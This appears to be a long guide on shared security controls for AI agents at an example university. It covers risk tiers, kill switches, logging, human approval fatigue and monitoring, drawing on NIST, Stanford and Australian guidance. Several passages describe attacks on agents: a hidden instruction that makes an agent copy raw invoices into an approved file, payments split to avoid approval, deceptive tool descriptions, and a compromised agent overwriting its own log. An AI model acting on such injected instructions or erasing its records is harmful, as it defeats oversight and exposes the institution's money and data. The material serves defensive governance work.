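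Inheritance also reduces paperwork. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, an organisation publishes a list of its common controls and names who provides each one. A senior official authorises a control before any system may inherit it, and that official can't also be the control's provider. System owners then don't have to assess the inherited controls or document how they work. The refund team's configuration record could be this short:

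```text
Application:   refund-agent
Owner:         student finance office
Risk tier:     high
Inherited:     identity, decision point, audit log, kill switch
Settings:      policy version 7, 5-minute credentials,
               log kept for 24 months
Own controls:  request form accepts only PDF and image files
```

An owner who records only "audit log: inherited" can miss a mismatch between the shared control and the application's risk. NIST cautions that an owner can't assume a control is adequate just because it has the right label, and must look at its parameters. For example, a shared log that keeps entries for 180 days suits library search but could fall just short of the EU AI Act's minimum retention period for a tool that ranks applicants.

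### Auditing 160 controls or four

If each of the 40 applications builds all four controls, auditors have 160 implementations to check. With a shared platform, they have four implementations and 40 configuration records. They still have to check every application's settings, but it is much easier to read that a limit is £200 than to establish whether a team's code enforces it.

Suppose auditing a local control takes two days, auditing a shared one takes ten days because more depends on it, and checking a record takes half an hour.

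| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate controls | 160 × 2 days | 320 days |
| Shared controls | 4 × 10 days + 40 × ½ hour | 42.5 days |

On these assumptions, sharing controls saves auditing time once there are six applications. The figure of 160 is an upper estimate, because the transcription tool and similar tools may not need all four controls.

Sharing controls reduces the number of audits but not necessarily the risk. Suppose every implementation, local or shared, has a 5% chance of a serious fault. With 160 separate controls, the university should expect eight faults, each weakening one application. With four shared controls, it should expect 0.2 faults, each weakening all 40 applications, so the expected number of lost protections is still eight (0.2 × 40). There is an 81% chance that no shared control has a fault, and a 19% chance that all 40 applications lose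 a protection at once. NIST also warns that common controls can introduce a single point of failure.

The university therefore becomes safer only if it spends some of the saved time on the shared controls. If extra testing cut the controls' chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, the expected number of weakened protections would fall from 8 to 1.6.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

The catalogue leaves the university to choose its own settings for agents. NIST plans to help by providing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. The planned overlays include some for single agents and some for groups of agents.

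NIST's work on the overlays is behind schedule. It aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In a January outline, NIST (2026) moved the first drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June, and put the overlay for agents last in the series. It planned to finalise every volume in 2027, if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST announced a new name for the project on its web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline, which covers predictive AI.

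A finished overlay might also leave many parameter values unspecified. In its outline, NIST adds explanatory text to all 11 sample controls but proposes to adjust a parameter for only one, vulnerability scanning. NIST describes the sample as illustrative, so the final version may go further. NIST also assumes in this series that an organisation already has its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which a small college may not have.

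### Stanford University's framework

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework* is a more complete scheme that an institution can copy now. It covers AI systems that use the university's administrative data (such as student and financial records), other high-risk data or health information. The framework says it is "not a policy or a mandate", but it also says that nobody may deploy a system that has failed review.

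Each system receives a risk tier and an agent category. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* describes the tiers, and each tier's oversight includes that of the tiers below it.

| Risk tier | Typical features | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal, read-only, easy to reverse | Search, research chatbot | Self-deployment checklist |
| Moderate | Analyses internal data, informs decisions, uses tools within set workflows | Customer service chatbot, budget forecasts | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests, a route to a human |
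| High | Acts on sensitive data, works across core systems without oversight, or does things that are hard to reverse | Admissions screening, financial aid decisions, medical diagnosis aids | Human oversight, data risk assessment, annual review, tested kill switch |

The agent category depends on whom the agent acts for and who sees its output.

| Category | Acts for | Credentials | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
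| Individual | One person | That person's account | Sensitive data leaves the university |
| Internal workflow | A department or service | A service or departmental account | Privileged actions at scale |
| External-facing | The university, in front of outsiders | A system account | Legal, regulatory and reputational harm |

The owner of a system completes a checklist and chooses the tier and category before deploying it. For a low- or moderate-risk system built on approved products, the owner certifies the answers and can deploy it immediately. A high-risk system, or any third-party product that Stanford hasn't approved, needs a data risk assessment by the university's privacy and security offices.

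The category changes what the owner has to prepare, but not which of these two routes applies. A moderate-risk chatbot for the public can launch without review, just like a moderate-risk assistant for one employee. An external-facing agent needs a documented threat model and a notice telling people they are dealing with AI. An internal workflow agent needs a list of permitted tools and a trial environment, and its owner reviews its access every quarter.

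The framework doesn't clearly place students in one category. Stanford University lists them among the outsiders served by external-facing agents, but the framework's own summary includes them in the audience for internal agents. The refund agent could therefore belong to either category. It needs an assessment either way, but only one category requires a threat model, so an institution that copies the scheme should decide which category students belong in.

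An owner must send a running system back for classification after any of these events:

- it gains access to new data
- it gains a new tool or permission to write
- its audience changes, for example when a team starts sharing a personal agent
- its model changes materially, or somebody rewrites its instructions in a way that affects what it can do
- it comes under different laws or regulations
- an incident or near miss reveals an unknown risk
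- its use changes
- a change brings it within the framework's scope for the first time.

Most of these are events that somebody could notice on a particular day. A State of Oklahoma standard for agents describes a slower problem, "automation drift", in which an agent's behaviour, or people's reliance on it, gradually moves beyond what the organisation approved. If advisers start accepting every suggestion from a course-recommendation tool without reading it, the tool in effect makes the decisions, though nobody has changed a setting. An annual review might catch this, but Stanford requires one only for the high tier.

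An institution can classify a product's features separately. According to Stanford University's *Responsible AI for everyone*, staff may use the chat feature of Claude for Education with all data except health information. Two other features, Claude Code and Cowork, may handle health information only through Stanford's AI gateway. Shared controls such as this gateway can therefore expand what an application is allowed to do as well as restrict it.

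### Settings for three applications

The example university could use the same tiers and categories. The settings below are suggestions, and most require only changing a value in the platform.

| Setting | Drafting assistant | Refund agent | Admissions chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier and category | Moderate, individual | High, internal workflow | Moderate, external-facing |
| Identity | Its own, acting for the user | Its own, acting for the student, with the finance office's authority to pay | Its own, while visitors stay anonymous |
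| Scope | Documents the user may open, except exam papers; writes drafts only | £200 per refund, £3,000 a day, original account only | Published admissions pages, read-only |
| Approval | The user reads and sends every draft | A clerk approves each refund in the first month, then none within scope | None for answers; staff approve the source pages |
| Log detail | Names of documents, without their text | Every decision, amount and result, with hashes of attachments | Questions and answers for 30 days, with personal details removed |
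| Credential life | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Time from alarm to stop | 1 hour | 1 minute, in working hours | 15 minutes, at any hour |

For the drafting assistant, the table departs from Stanford University's rule that an individual agent uses its owner's account. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* also advises people to avoid connecting agents directly to personal accounts where they can.

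The refund agent's approval setting is the most debatable. *Know Your Risks* recommends human approval for spending, external messages and changes to official records, and a refund involves all three. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* also requires human oversight of financial actions. Approving every refund would be feasible at first. The £3,000 daily limit allows at most 21 refunds of £140, which would take a clerk 42 minutes a day at two minutes each.

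After 20 working days, the clerk could have checked 420 refunds. If all were correct, the university could be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate on ordinary requests was below 0.7%. It would know much less about attacks, because an attacker can wait until the approvals stop. So the limits on amount and payee have to stay in place after the trial month.

The chatbot's credential can last a day because a thief could use it only to read public pages and make model calls, and a spending limit would cap the cost of those calls. But the chatbot needs someone on call at night, or an automatic stop, and the refund agent doesn't, so a higher tier doesn't require a stricter value in every row. The gateway can check the kill switch on every request for all three applications, since the check adds no more overhead for the chatbot than for the refund agent. The times in the last row differ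 because people take time to notice an alarm and decide what to do.

### When owners choose the wrong tier

An owner who chooses "moderate" can launch the same day, while choosing "high" means waiting for an assessment. Stanford University can discipline people for inaccurate self-certification, which may deter cheating but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Anthropic, for instance, had classified the test that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police as one of its lower-risk tests.

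Stanford University defines each risk tier as systems with "any of the following" features, which makes it easier to misclassify a system that fits more than one tier. A tool that only searches health records could count as low-risk because it is read-only, and arguably as high-risk because it handles health information. A rule that the highest matching tier applies would remove this ambiguity.

The platform can catch some errors automatically. It has a record of which tools and data an application has requested, so it can set a minimum tier that the owner may raise but not lower. Any application that requests the payment tool becomes high-risk, whatever its owner wrote. This check wouldn't catch a read-only application that ranks applicants, because the harm comes from what admissions staff do with the ranking.

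Somebody therefore has to read the records too. Suppose owners have certified 30 applications themselves and got three wrong. A reviewer who samples ten records has a 28% chance of missing all three errors. Reading all 30 takes only 15 hours at half an hour each, so a university of this size should check every record once a year.

### Low-risk applications that cause harm together

Suppose 12 low-risk tools, such as one for library reminders and another for timetable changes, are each allowed to email every student once a day. With 30,000 students, they could send 360,000 emails a day without any tool exceeding its scope. Students would probably stop reading them and miss the one about a fee deadline.

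The tiers don't reveal this problem because each describes only one application. NIST also asks organisations to assess the total risk from all their systems, including the connections between them. In the university's case, the gateway could count the emails each student receives from all applications and hold back the less urgent ones after the third. Besides saving work, a shared platform makes this limit possible, since a single application's team can't see the other teams' messages.

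Failures can also spread between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which a small flaw makes agents repeatedly hand unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true. Each agent might look harmless when assessed separately. Limiting the total calls per task would contain the repetition but not the false output.

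### Chains of tools and agents

A tool's risk depends on which application calls it. A program that extracts text from PDF files is harmless when library search uses it, but the refund agent bases payments on the text the program extracts. In the earlier procurement scenario, the attacker got in through a minor tool of this kind.

Stanford University applies the highest category in a chain of agents to the whole chain. If an individual agent calls an external-facing one, the whole chain has to meet the external-facing requirements. But the rule is written for agents that call other agents, so it doesn't clearly cover an ordinary program like the PDF extractor. Adding the extractor would require the refund agent to be classified again, but Stanford doesn't say that the extractor itself then needs stricter protection.

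The university could extend the rule to tools. The PDF extractor would get the same tier of protection against tampering as the refund agent, such as rules on who may update it and how the platform logs those updates, but not the refund agent's permissions. Library search could keep using a separate copy under looser rules, which fits the agencies' advice to keep high-risk agents in a separate domain.

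The rule can also subject too many applications to the strictest requirements. Suppose 25 applications use a shared search agent, and someone lets that agent ask the admissions chatbot for term dates. All 25 are now in a chain with an external-facing agent, so each needs a threat model and a legal check of its notice to users. If the university applied the same rule to risk tiers and the chatbot were high-risk, all 25 applications would need full reviews, which would take 500 hours at 20 hours each. Reviewers would probably start approving applications without much thought, and the top tier would no longer show which ones needed attention.

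Removing the unnecessary link is usually the best solution. The search agent can read term dates from a published table, which contains no free text that could carry an attacker's instructions. If the link is necessary, the gateway could apply the stricter settings only to the runs that use it, since each token lists the agents in the chain. This is less reliable if an agent saves text from one run and uses it in another, because the later run would appear unconnected to the risky source.

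### The dispute over high-risk use

All of this assumes that an institution may use agents for risky work if it controls them strictly enough. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies instead recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. They argue that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that the risks combine in ways that are difficult to predict. Until this improves, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

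They also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent at all. When the university cancels a field trip, for example, an ordinary program could refund everyone who paid for it without using a language model. The refund agent is useful mainly for requests that involve an explanation or unusual documents.

Other frameworks allow riskier uses with stricter controls. Stanford permits high-risk systems after an assessment, and its examples include admissions screening and medical diagnosis aids. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, as a best-practice guide according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) lists its four steps:

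1. Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers.
2. Make humans accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Help users act responsibly through transparency and training.

These steps cover how to limit and supervise an agent, while the agencies' advice covers which tasks to give it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls the framework "a living document" in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and asks organisations for case studies of responsible deployment.

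The agencies' guidance is less absolute than its headline advice. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. It also recommends expanding agents' access and autonomy in stages. Some of this could apply to an occasional serious step within a low-risk task, but it also looks like advice for organisations that will use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

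Two of the six agencies have since helped write guidance for much riskier work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The practices are mainly for AI developers, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The guidance doesn't withdraw the May advice, but it covers work with agents that clearly aren't low-risk, which some organisations already do.

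Much of the disagreement depends on whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after controls are in place, and the agencies don't say which they mean. Without controls, an agent that pays out money is high-risk. With a working daily limit, the refund agent can lose at most £3,000 a day, or £15,000 if nobody notices for a working week, and the university may be able to recover part of the loss. A finance director could reasonably call that low-risk.

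An institution should assign each application's tier according to the harm it could do without controls. Otherwise a team could cite its spending limit to argue for a lower tier, which might not require that limit. The decision to deploy can depend on the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The experiments described earlier suggest that a narrow scope stops most attacks, at least on simulated tasks, and the remaining attacks matter less when a limit caps the loss from each one.

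By this reasoning, the refund agent is defensible, at least after its trial month, even though it conflicts with a strict reading of the agencies' advice. An agent that rejected applicants on its own would not be defensible, because no setting caps the harm of an unfair rejection, and an applicant who has gone to another university can't easily get the place back. The university could require a person to read every application before a rejection, but then the agent would save little work.

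## Which controls belong in a minimal set

The university's platform has four shared controls, but published lists of essential controls vary in length. Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimal" set of fourteen items for smaller companies, including a purpose statement, a risk classification and two owners for each agent. *ClawNet* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists only three. Building too few controls leaves gaps, but an institution that treats fourteen items as equally urgent may finish none of them properly.

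A removal test can help decide whether a control belongs in the minimal set. The test is to remove one control, assume that the others work perfectly, and look for a failure that they can't prevent or can't reveal. If there is one, the control is necessary. Oswal and Cadeddu defend their own list this way, but they concede that the test can't prove a list complete. It also doesn't settle whether a necessary control should be separate, part of another control, or a duty for each application's team.

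### The four controls under the test

| Control removed | Failure that the other three leave |
|---|---|
| Identity | The gateway can't tell whether a payment request comes from the refund agent or library search, so it has to give both the same permissions |
| Scoping | A hijacked refund agent sends £9,000 to an attacker, and the log shows this only after the money has gone |
| Logging | A student disputes a refund, and nobody can establish which agent, request or policy led to it |
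| Kill switch | The refund agent keeps making wrong payments within its limits while operators watch |

Identity has the clearest case for inclusion because the other three controls depend on it. Stanford University calls it the foundation for every other control in its framework. Without separate identities, such as when applications share a service account, the log can't show which application acted, and an operator can't stop one application without stopping the others.

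A minimal set needs logging even though the finance system keeps its own records. Those records show that £140 left the account, but not which requests the gateway refused, which version of the policy applied or whom the agent was acting for.

Of the four controls, the kill switch's place in a minimal set is the least certain. Without one, operators could still stop the refund agent by changing its policy to permit nothing or by revoking its credentials.

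### Whether a kill switch is just an empty scope

The gateway refuses the refund agent's requests whether the kill switch is on or the agent's policy is empty. Oswal and Cadeddu accordingly place the kill switch inside governance, together with scoping. Their switch refuses the agent's next request, as an empty policy would, although they argue that a control that can only refuse new requests is not enough for an agent that acts in a loop. Stanford University instead bases the switch on identity, requiring that the agent's owner or the information security office be able to revoke the agent's identity in a single action.

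A kill switch and an empty policy work differently during an incident. Staff on the rota should be able to stop the refund agent but not raise its limit to £2,000. If they had to edit its policy to stop it, they would need a permission that also let them raise the limit. They would also have to restore the right version of the policy afterwards, whereas releasing a kill switch leaves version 7 unchanged. Emptying the policy also wouldn't stop payments already waiting in the evening queue.

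An institution could count only identity, scoping and logging as controls, and treat the kill switch as a special operation within scoping. The kill switch would still need its own stored state, operators and drills, and people are less likely to forget these if it is listed separately.

### Finding agents that nobody registered

An inventory passes the removal test easily. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the other controls all depend on the agent participating. The platform can authenticate an agent that presents itself, decide on a request that an agent submits, and record what it then does. If a lecturer runs an agent on a laptop using their own password, the platform may be unable to do any of these.

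The identity control can cover part of the inventory through the trusted registry that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. If the platform issues credentials only to registered agents, an unregistered agent can't use the tool gateway. It can still open files through the lecturer's account, though, so somebody has to look for it.

Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several sources and investigating where they disagree. At the university, the comparison might look like this.

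| Agent | Appears in code | Running | Holds a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned timetable pilot | Yes | No | No |
| Unknown program on a library server | No | Yes | Yes |

The pilot is harmless while nobody runs it. The unknown program needs immediate attention because it holds a credential and nobody knows who wrote it. The lecturer's laptop agent might not appear in any of these columns, so the university would also have to check network traffic. Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested software for scanning code, but their running system doesn't use it yet, so they can't say how many agents such a search would find.

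The register can be part of identity, but the search doesn't fit under any of the four controls because it runs periodically across the whole institution and doesn't decide on individual actions. The university needs the search in addition to the platform's controls.

### What an agent is made of

Provenance is the record of an agent's components and where each came from. Oswal and Cadeddu imagine an agent in which someone has replaced a software component with a compromised version. The agent authenticates correctly, requests only permitted actions and appears accurately in the log, so none of the four controls reveals the replacement.

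They also count the model, the prompt and the tool descriptions as components. A model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, so an attacker who edits one can change an agent's behaviour without touching any code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

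*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) identifies a related weakness in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Each add-on in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, declares its own permissions, but nothing independently checks that the add-on's behaviour matches them. A compromised OpenClaw agent can also overwrite its own log.

The four controls can cover much of provenance. The rule that gives the refund agent its identity can include a hash of the approved software package, so an altered copy gets no certificate. The agencies recommend that agents prove they are running unmodified code. The tool gateway can supply tool descriptions from an approved copy, and the log already includes the model and prompt versions. These records help investigators work out whether a harmful action came from a bad choice by the model, a manipulated description or a compromised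 component.

The package may still have been corrupt when the university approved it, and a supplier may change a model without changing its name. Somebody therefore has to examine components before approval and test the agent again after a supplier's update. This is mainly a job for the application's team, since the platform team doesn't know what a good refund decision looks like.

### Human approval

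A person approving an action can consider facts that no system holds, such as a complaint a student made by phone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found human approval in 15 production systems, making it and scope settings the two most widely deployed kinds of safeguard in industry.

Approval can be implemented as a third outcome at the policy decision point, which then allows a request, refuses it or refers it to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that refuses dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and refers everything else to a person. To keep default deny, the university should refer only the actions that the policy lists for approval.

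Approval doesn't replace other limits. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attackers split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. This always worked when there was no limit on the total, and never worked when there was one.

#### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, a coding agent, has traditionally asked its users before running commands, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone is little proof of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

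Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected only 143 of these commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 943.

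Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with the classifier. The testers worked in a practice environment, and a finance clerk responsible for real money may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, or they may disagree with plans more often.

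*Approve What, Exactly?* measured an average of 0.75 approval requests per harmless task. At that rate, the university's 600 daily tasks would produce 450 requests a day, or 15 hours of work at two minutes each.

#### What the approver sees

An attentive reviewer can still lack the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

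They tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
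| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last step only rearranged that information and may have made no difference to unsafe approvals (95% interval: 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more). Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers probably had more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one bad refund a month.

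The third and fourth screens need a reliable history of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues got this history from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. Good approval therefore depends on logging as well as scoping.

People can also approve an agent's work after it is done but before it takes effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted their users less. The university could hold the day's refunds until 17:00 and let a clerk check the whole list.

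Fatigue can also weaken the evidence from the refund agent's trial month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. The clerk's 420 approvals support an error rate below 0.7% only if the clerk would have noticed every error. If the clerk noticed one error in seven, roughly the testers' rate, the same record would be consistent with an error rate of about 5%. The university could estimate how often the clerk notices errors by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and blocking any that the clerk approves.

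Approval belongs in the minimal set as one possible result of a scoping check. The platform can provide the approval screen and record the decision, while the application's owner chooses the few actions that justify interrupting someone.

### Behavioural monitoring

Monitoring compares an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and raises an alarm while there is still time to act. Suppose the drafting assistant opens 400 personnel files in one night for a manager who usually opens five a day. The manager has the right to open each file, so every request is within scope. The log records all 400, but if nobody reads it until the next audit, nobody will know to use the kill switch before then.

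Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor agents continuously in its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. For example, it recommends watching closely to check that an agent that isn't allowed to delete emails or audit logs doesn't do so. A working gateway would block the deletion anyway, so monitoring is a second check on scoping here. Monitoring contributes more in the case of the personnel files, where no rule forbids the action.

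Monitoring can still be part of logging, because it reads the same entries and uses the kill switch to act. The platform can run the alarms, but each application's team has to define what is normal, since opening 400 documents in a night might be routine for library search.

### A named owner

An agent can outlast the team that built it. The platform would still identify it, limit it and log its actions, but nobody would have the job of correcting its policy, answering a student's complaint or deciding whether to restart it after a stop.

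Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the New South Wales government, recommends one accountable owner for each agent and a default limit of three to five agents per owner. The university would need at least eight owners if all 40 of its applications were agents. The limit is useful because a person who nominally owns 40 agents probably can't supervise any of them well.

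Ownership is a duty that an institution assigns to a person, and software can't perform it. The platform can help by storing the owner's name in the agent's identity record and refusing to renew the agent's credential when that field is empty or the owner has left. The owner's manager is responsible for checking whether the owner reads the alerts.

The right owner also depends on the application. The University of Vermont tells users to treat an agent's actions as their own. That is reasonable when a lecturer directs a drafting assistant, but a student who asks for a refund has no control over how the refund agent works.

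### Why published lists differ in length

| Question | Yang and colleagues | The university's platform | Oswal and Cadeddu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist? | Not covered | Register within identity, separate search | Discovery |
| Who is acting? | Identity binding | Identity | Identity |
| What may it do? | Scoped authorisation | Scoping | Governance |
| How can someone stop it? | Owners can revoke permissions | Kill switch | Within governance |
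| What happened? | Action-level accountability | Logging | Attestation |
| What is it made of? | Not covered | Checks within identity and logging, review by the application's team | Supply chain |

Yang and colleagues designed ClawNet for people whose agents negotiate with one another, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's. Identity binding ties each operation to one agent and its human owner. Scoped authorisation blocks operations outside the agent's permissions and refers them to the owner. Action-level accountability records the operation, owner, agent, result and time in an append-only log. ClawNet also backs up files before each change so the owner can undo it, but Yang and colleagues don't count this as a separate primitive.

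ClawNet can leave out discovery because it runs every agent that takes part. Oswal and Cadeddu can't assume that a company's platform has a record of every agent.

The lists also differ in how they divide controls. Oswal and Cadeddu separate primitives that can fail independently or work on different timescales. They list supply chain separately because an agent's components are checked before a request, and the result can become outdated between requests. They include it even though their own control system doesn't yet make this check, because a list that exactly matched what they had built would only describe their software. Koch and Wellbrock's list has fourteen items because they also count documents and staff duties.

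Controls with similar names can include different things. In ClawNet, identity binding also includes an agent gradually learning its owner's habits and values. This might help the agent represent its owner, but it wouldn't let a gateway verify which agent was calling.

### What official texts ask for

None of the four official texts compared here is an ordinary legal requirement. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes an appendix of security prerequisites to meet before introducing agents. The DTA addendum, announced on 4 June (DTA, 2026), uses "must" and "should", but DTA describes it as best-practice guidance that agencies are expected to apply. Digital NSW says its guidance is not mandatory, and Stanford University says the same of its framework.

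In the table, "prerequisite" means an item is in the agencies' appendix, and "advised" in the agencies' column means it appears only in the main text.

| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | DTA | Digital NSW | Stanford University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Prerequisite: strong authentication | Must: unique identity | "Ideally a unique identity" | Must, but personal agents use their owner's |
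| Scoping | Prerequisite | Must | Advised | Must |
| Logging | Advised | Auditable records suggested | Advised | Must |
| Kill switch | Advised: interruption during a task | Must | Advised: tested shutdown paths | Must: tested |
| Inventory | Advised | Should: "control tower" showing running agents | Advised: register before production | Advised |
| Provenance | Prerequisite: supply-chain checks | Should: list of tools | Advised: list of components | Model and prompt versions in logs |
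| Human approval | Advised for high-impact actions | Must: human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions | Advised: decide what needs approval | Advised for seven kinds of action |
| Monitoring | Prerequisite: watch for unusual behaviour | Must | Advised | Depends on tier and category |
| Accountable owner | Advised: assign responsibility | Must: a human | Advised: a named owner | Must: a person or team |
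| Only in this text | Refuse any agent or key missing from the registry | Stay in early design until data is confirmed fit | Three to five agents per owner | Revoke an identity in a single action |

All four texts cover all nine controls in some form, if the agencies' main text counts, so official agreement can't show which controls need a separate mechanism. The texts differ more in how strict they are. For example, Digital NSW lists data readiness as something to check before a pilot, but only DTA tells agencies not to go beyond early design or experiments without it.

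The agencies' appendix would be inadequate as a complete list. It mostly contains general security practice, and an institution that followed nothing else could launch the refund agent without an audit log, human approval or a kill switch. The agencies evidently don't intend this. In their conclusion they call explicit accountability and human oversight "essential prerequisites", although the appendix lists neither.

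Stanford University's pages are also inconsistent about the kill switch. The framework's lifecycle table calls for a tested kill switch in every agent category, including personal assistants, while the page on risk tiers lists it only for high-risk systems. The stricter requirement is hard to meet for an assistant that uses its user's account, because disabling that account cuts off both.

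## A minimal set at work in one institution

The example university can write its minimum set of controls on one page. Some of these requirements are looser than the settings suggested earlier for particular applications, because every agent has to meet them.

```text
MINIMUM CONTROLS FOR AI AGENTS

1. Register
   Every agent has an entry with its purpose, owner, deputy,
   tools, risk tier and safe state.
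   An agent without a current owner gets no credential.

2. Identity
   An agent that acts for more than one person has its own identity.
   Its credential lasts 24 hours at most, or 5 minutes if it can pay.

3. Access
   The tool gateway refuses any action that no policy lists.
   Every agent has a daily limit on model costs. An agent that can
   pay also has a limit per payment and per day.

4. Log
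   The gateways record every decision and result in one central log.
   No agent can add, change or delete an entry.
   The external auditor receives the latest hash every hour.

5. Stop
   Anyone on the technical rota can halt an agent.
   The head of security or a deputy can halt the whole platform.
   Staff test both stops twice a year.
```

Under item 2, the drafting assistant may use Dr Okafor's account as long as it only drafts text for her. The register should also list tools that aren't agents, since a supplier's update may turn one into an agent.

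### The order of building

The register comes first because it needs no new software and shows what the platform has to handle. At half an hour per application, it takes 20 hours. Internet2, a network organisation for US universities, suggests that the heads of IT, security, procurement, research and academic affairs meet before the semester starts. They should be able to say which AI services are already in use and who is accountable for each.

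Identity and the log come next, and the university can build them together when it sets up the gateways. For the first few weeks the gateways only observe. The log then shows which tools each agent uses, and the owners can use that record as a starting point for their policies. They still have to ask whether the agent needs each of those tools.

The stop is a small addition once every request carries an agent's name, so it can come before default deny. Default deny comes last because a mistaken rule blocks legitimate work, and the weeks of observation reveal most such mistakes beforehand. The refund agent gets permission to pay only once all five items work.

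Koch and Wellbrock propose a similar 90-day sequence for a company's first agent. From day 46 to day 70, the agent runs in "shadow mode", processing cases alongside staff without affecting real systems. From day 71 to day 85, it handles real cases with human approval, and staff test the kill switch. The university should test the switch earlier, in shadow mode, because an agent that works on real cases may need stopping on its first day. Koch and Wellbrock have no field data on how well their plan works.

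*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) reports that Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences, deliberately built the technology first so that a pilot would reveal which decisions needed an owner. Engineers ended up deciding which models to offer and who could use the restricted ones, without written criteria. This worked for 300 users, but the engineers applied inconsistent thresholds and left little audit trail.

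Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that the US bank BNY also began with a platform, then trained its staff, and then gave autonomous agents work in its core operations. Neither account compares institutions that built in different orders, so the main argument for the university's order is that each control relies on the ones before it.

### One refund from request to log entry

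At 10:00 on a Monday, after the refund agent has finished its trial month, a student asks for £140 back for the cancelled field trip. The delays below are estimates for the university, based on the measurements of other systems described earlier.

| Step | Component | Check | Delay from the check | Delay from the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The request form arrives | Refund application | The student has signed in, and the form names one payment, which sets the task's scope | 0.01 s | None |
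| 2. The agent starts a run | SPIRE | The software package, account and machine match the rule for "refund-agent" | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| 3. The agent asks for a token to read payments | Authorisation server | The student's own token is valid, and this agent may act for students | 0.05 s | None |
| 4. The model chooses to look up the payment | Model gateway | The agent has not used up its daily model budget | 0.01 s | 4 s |
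| 5. The agent reads the payment | Tool gateway and decision point | Certificate, token, kill switch, policy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 6. The model proposes a refund of £140 | Model gateway | Daily model budget again | 0.01 s | 4 s |
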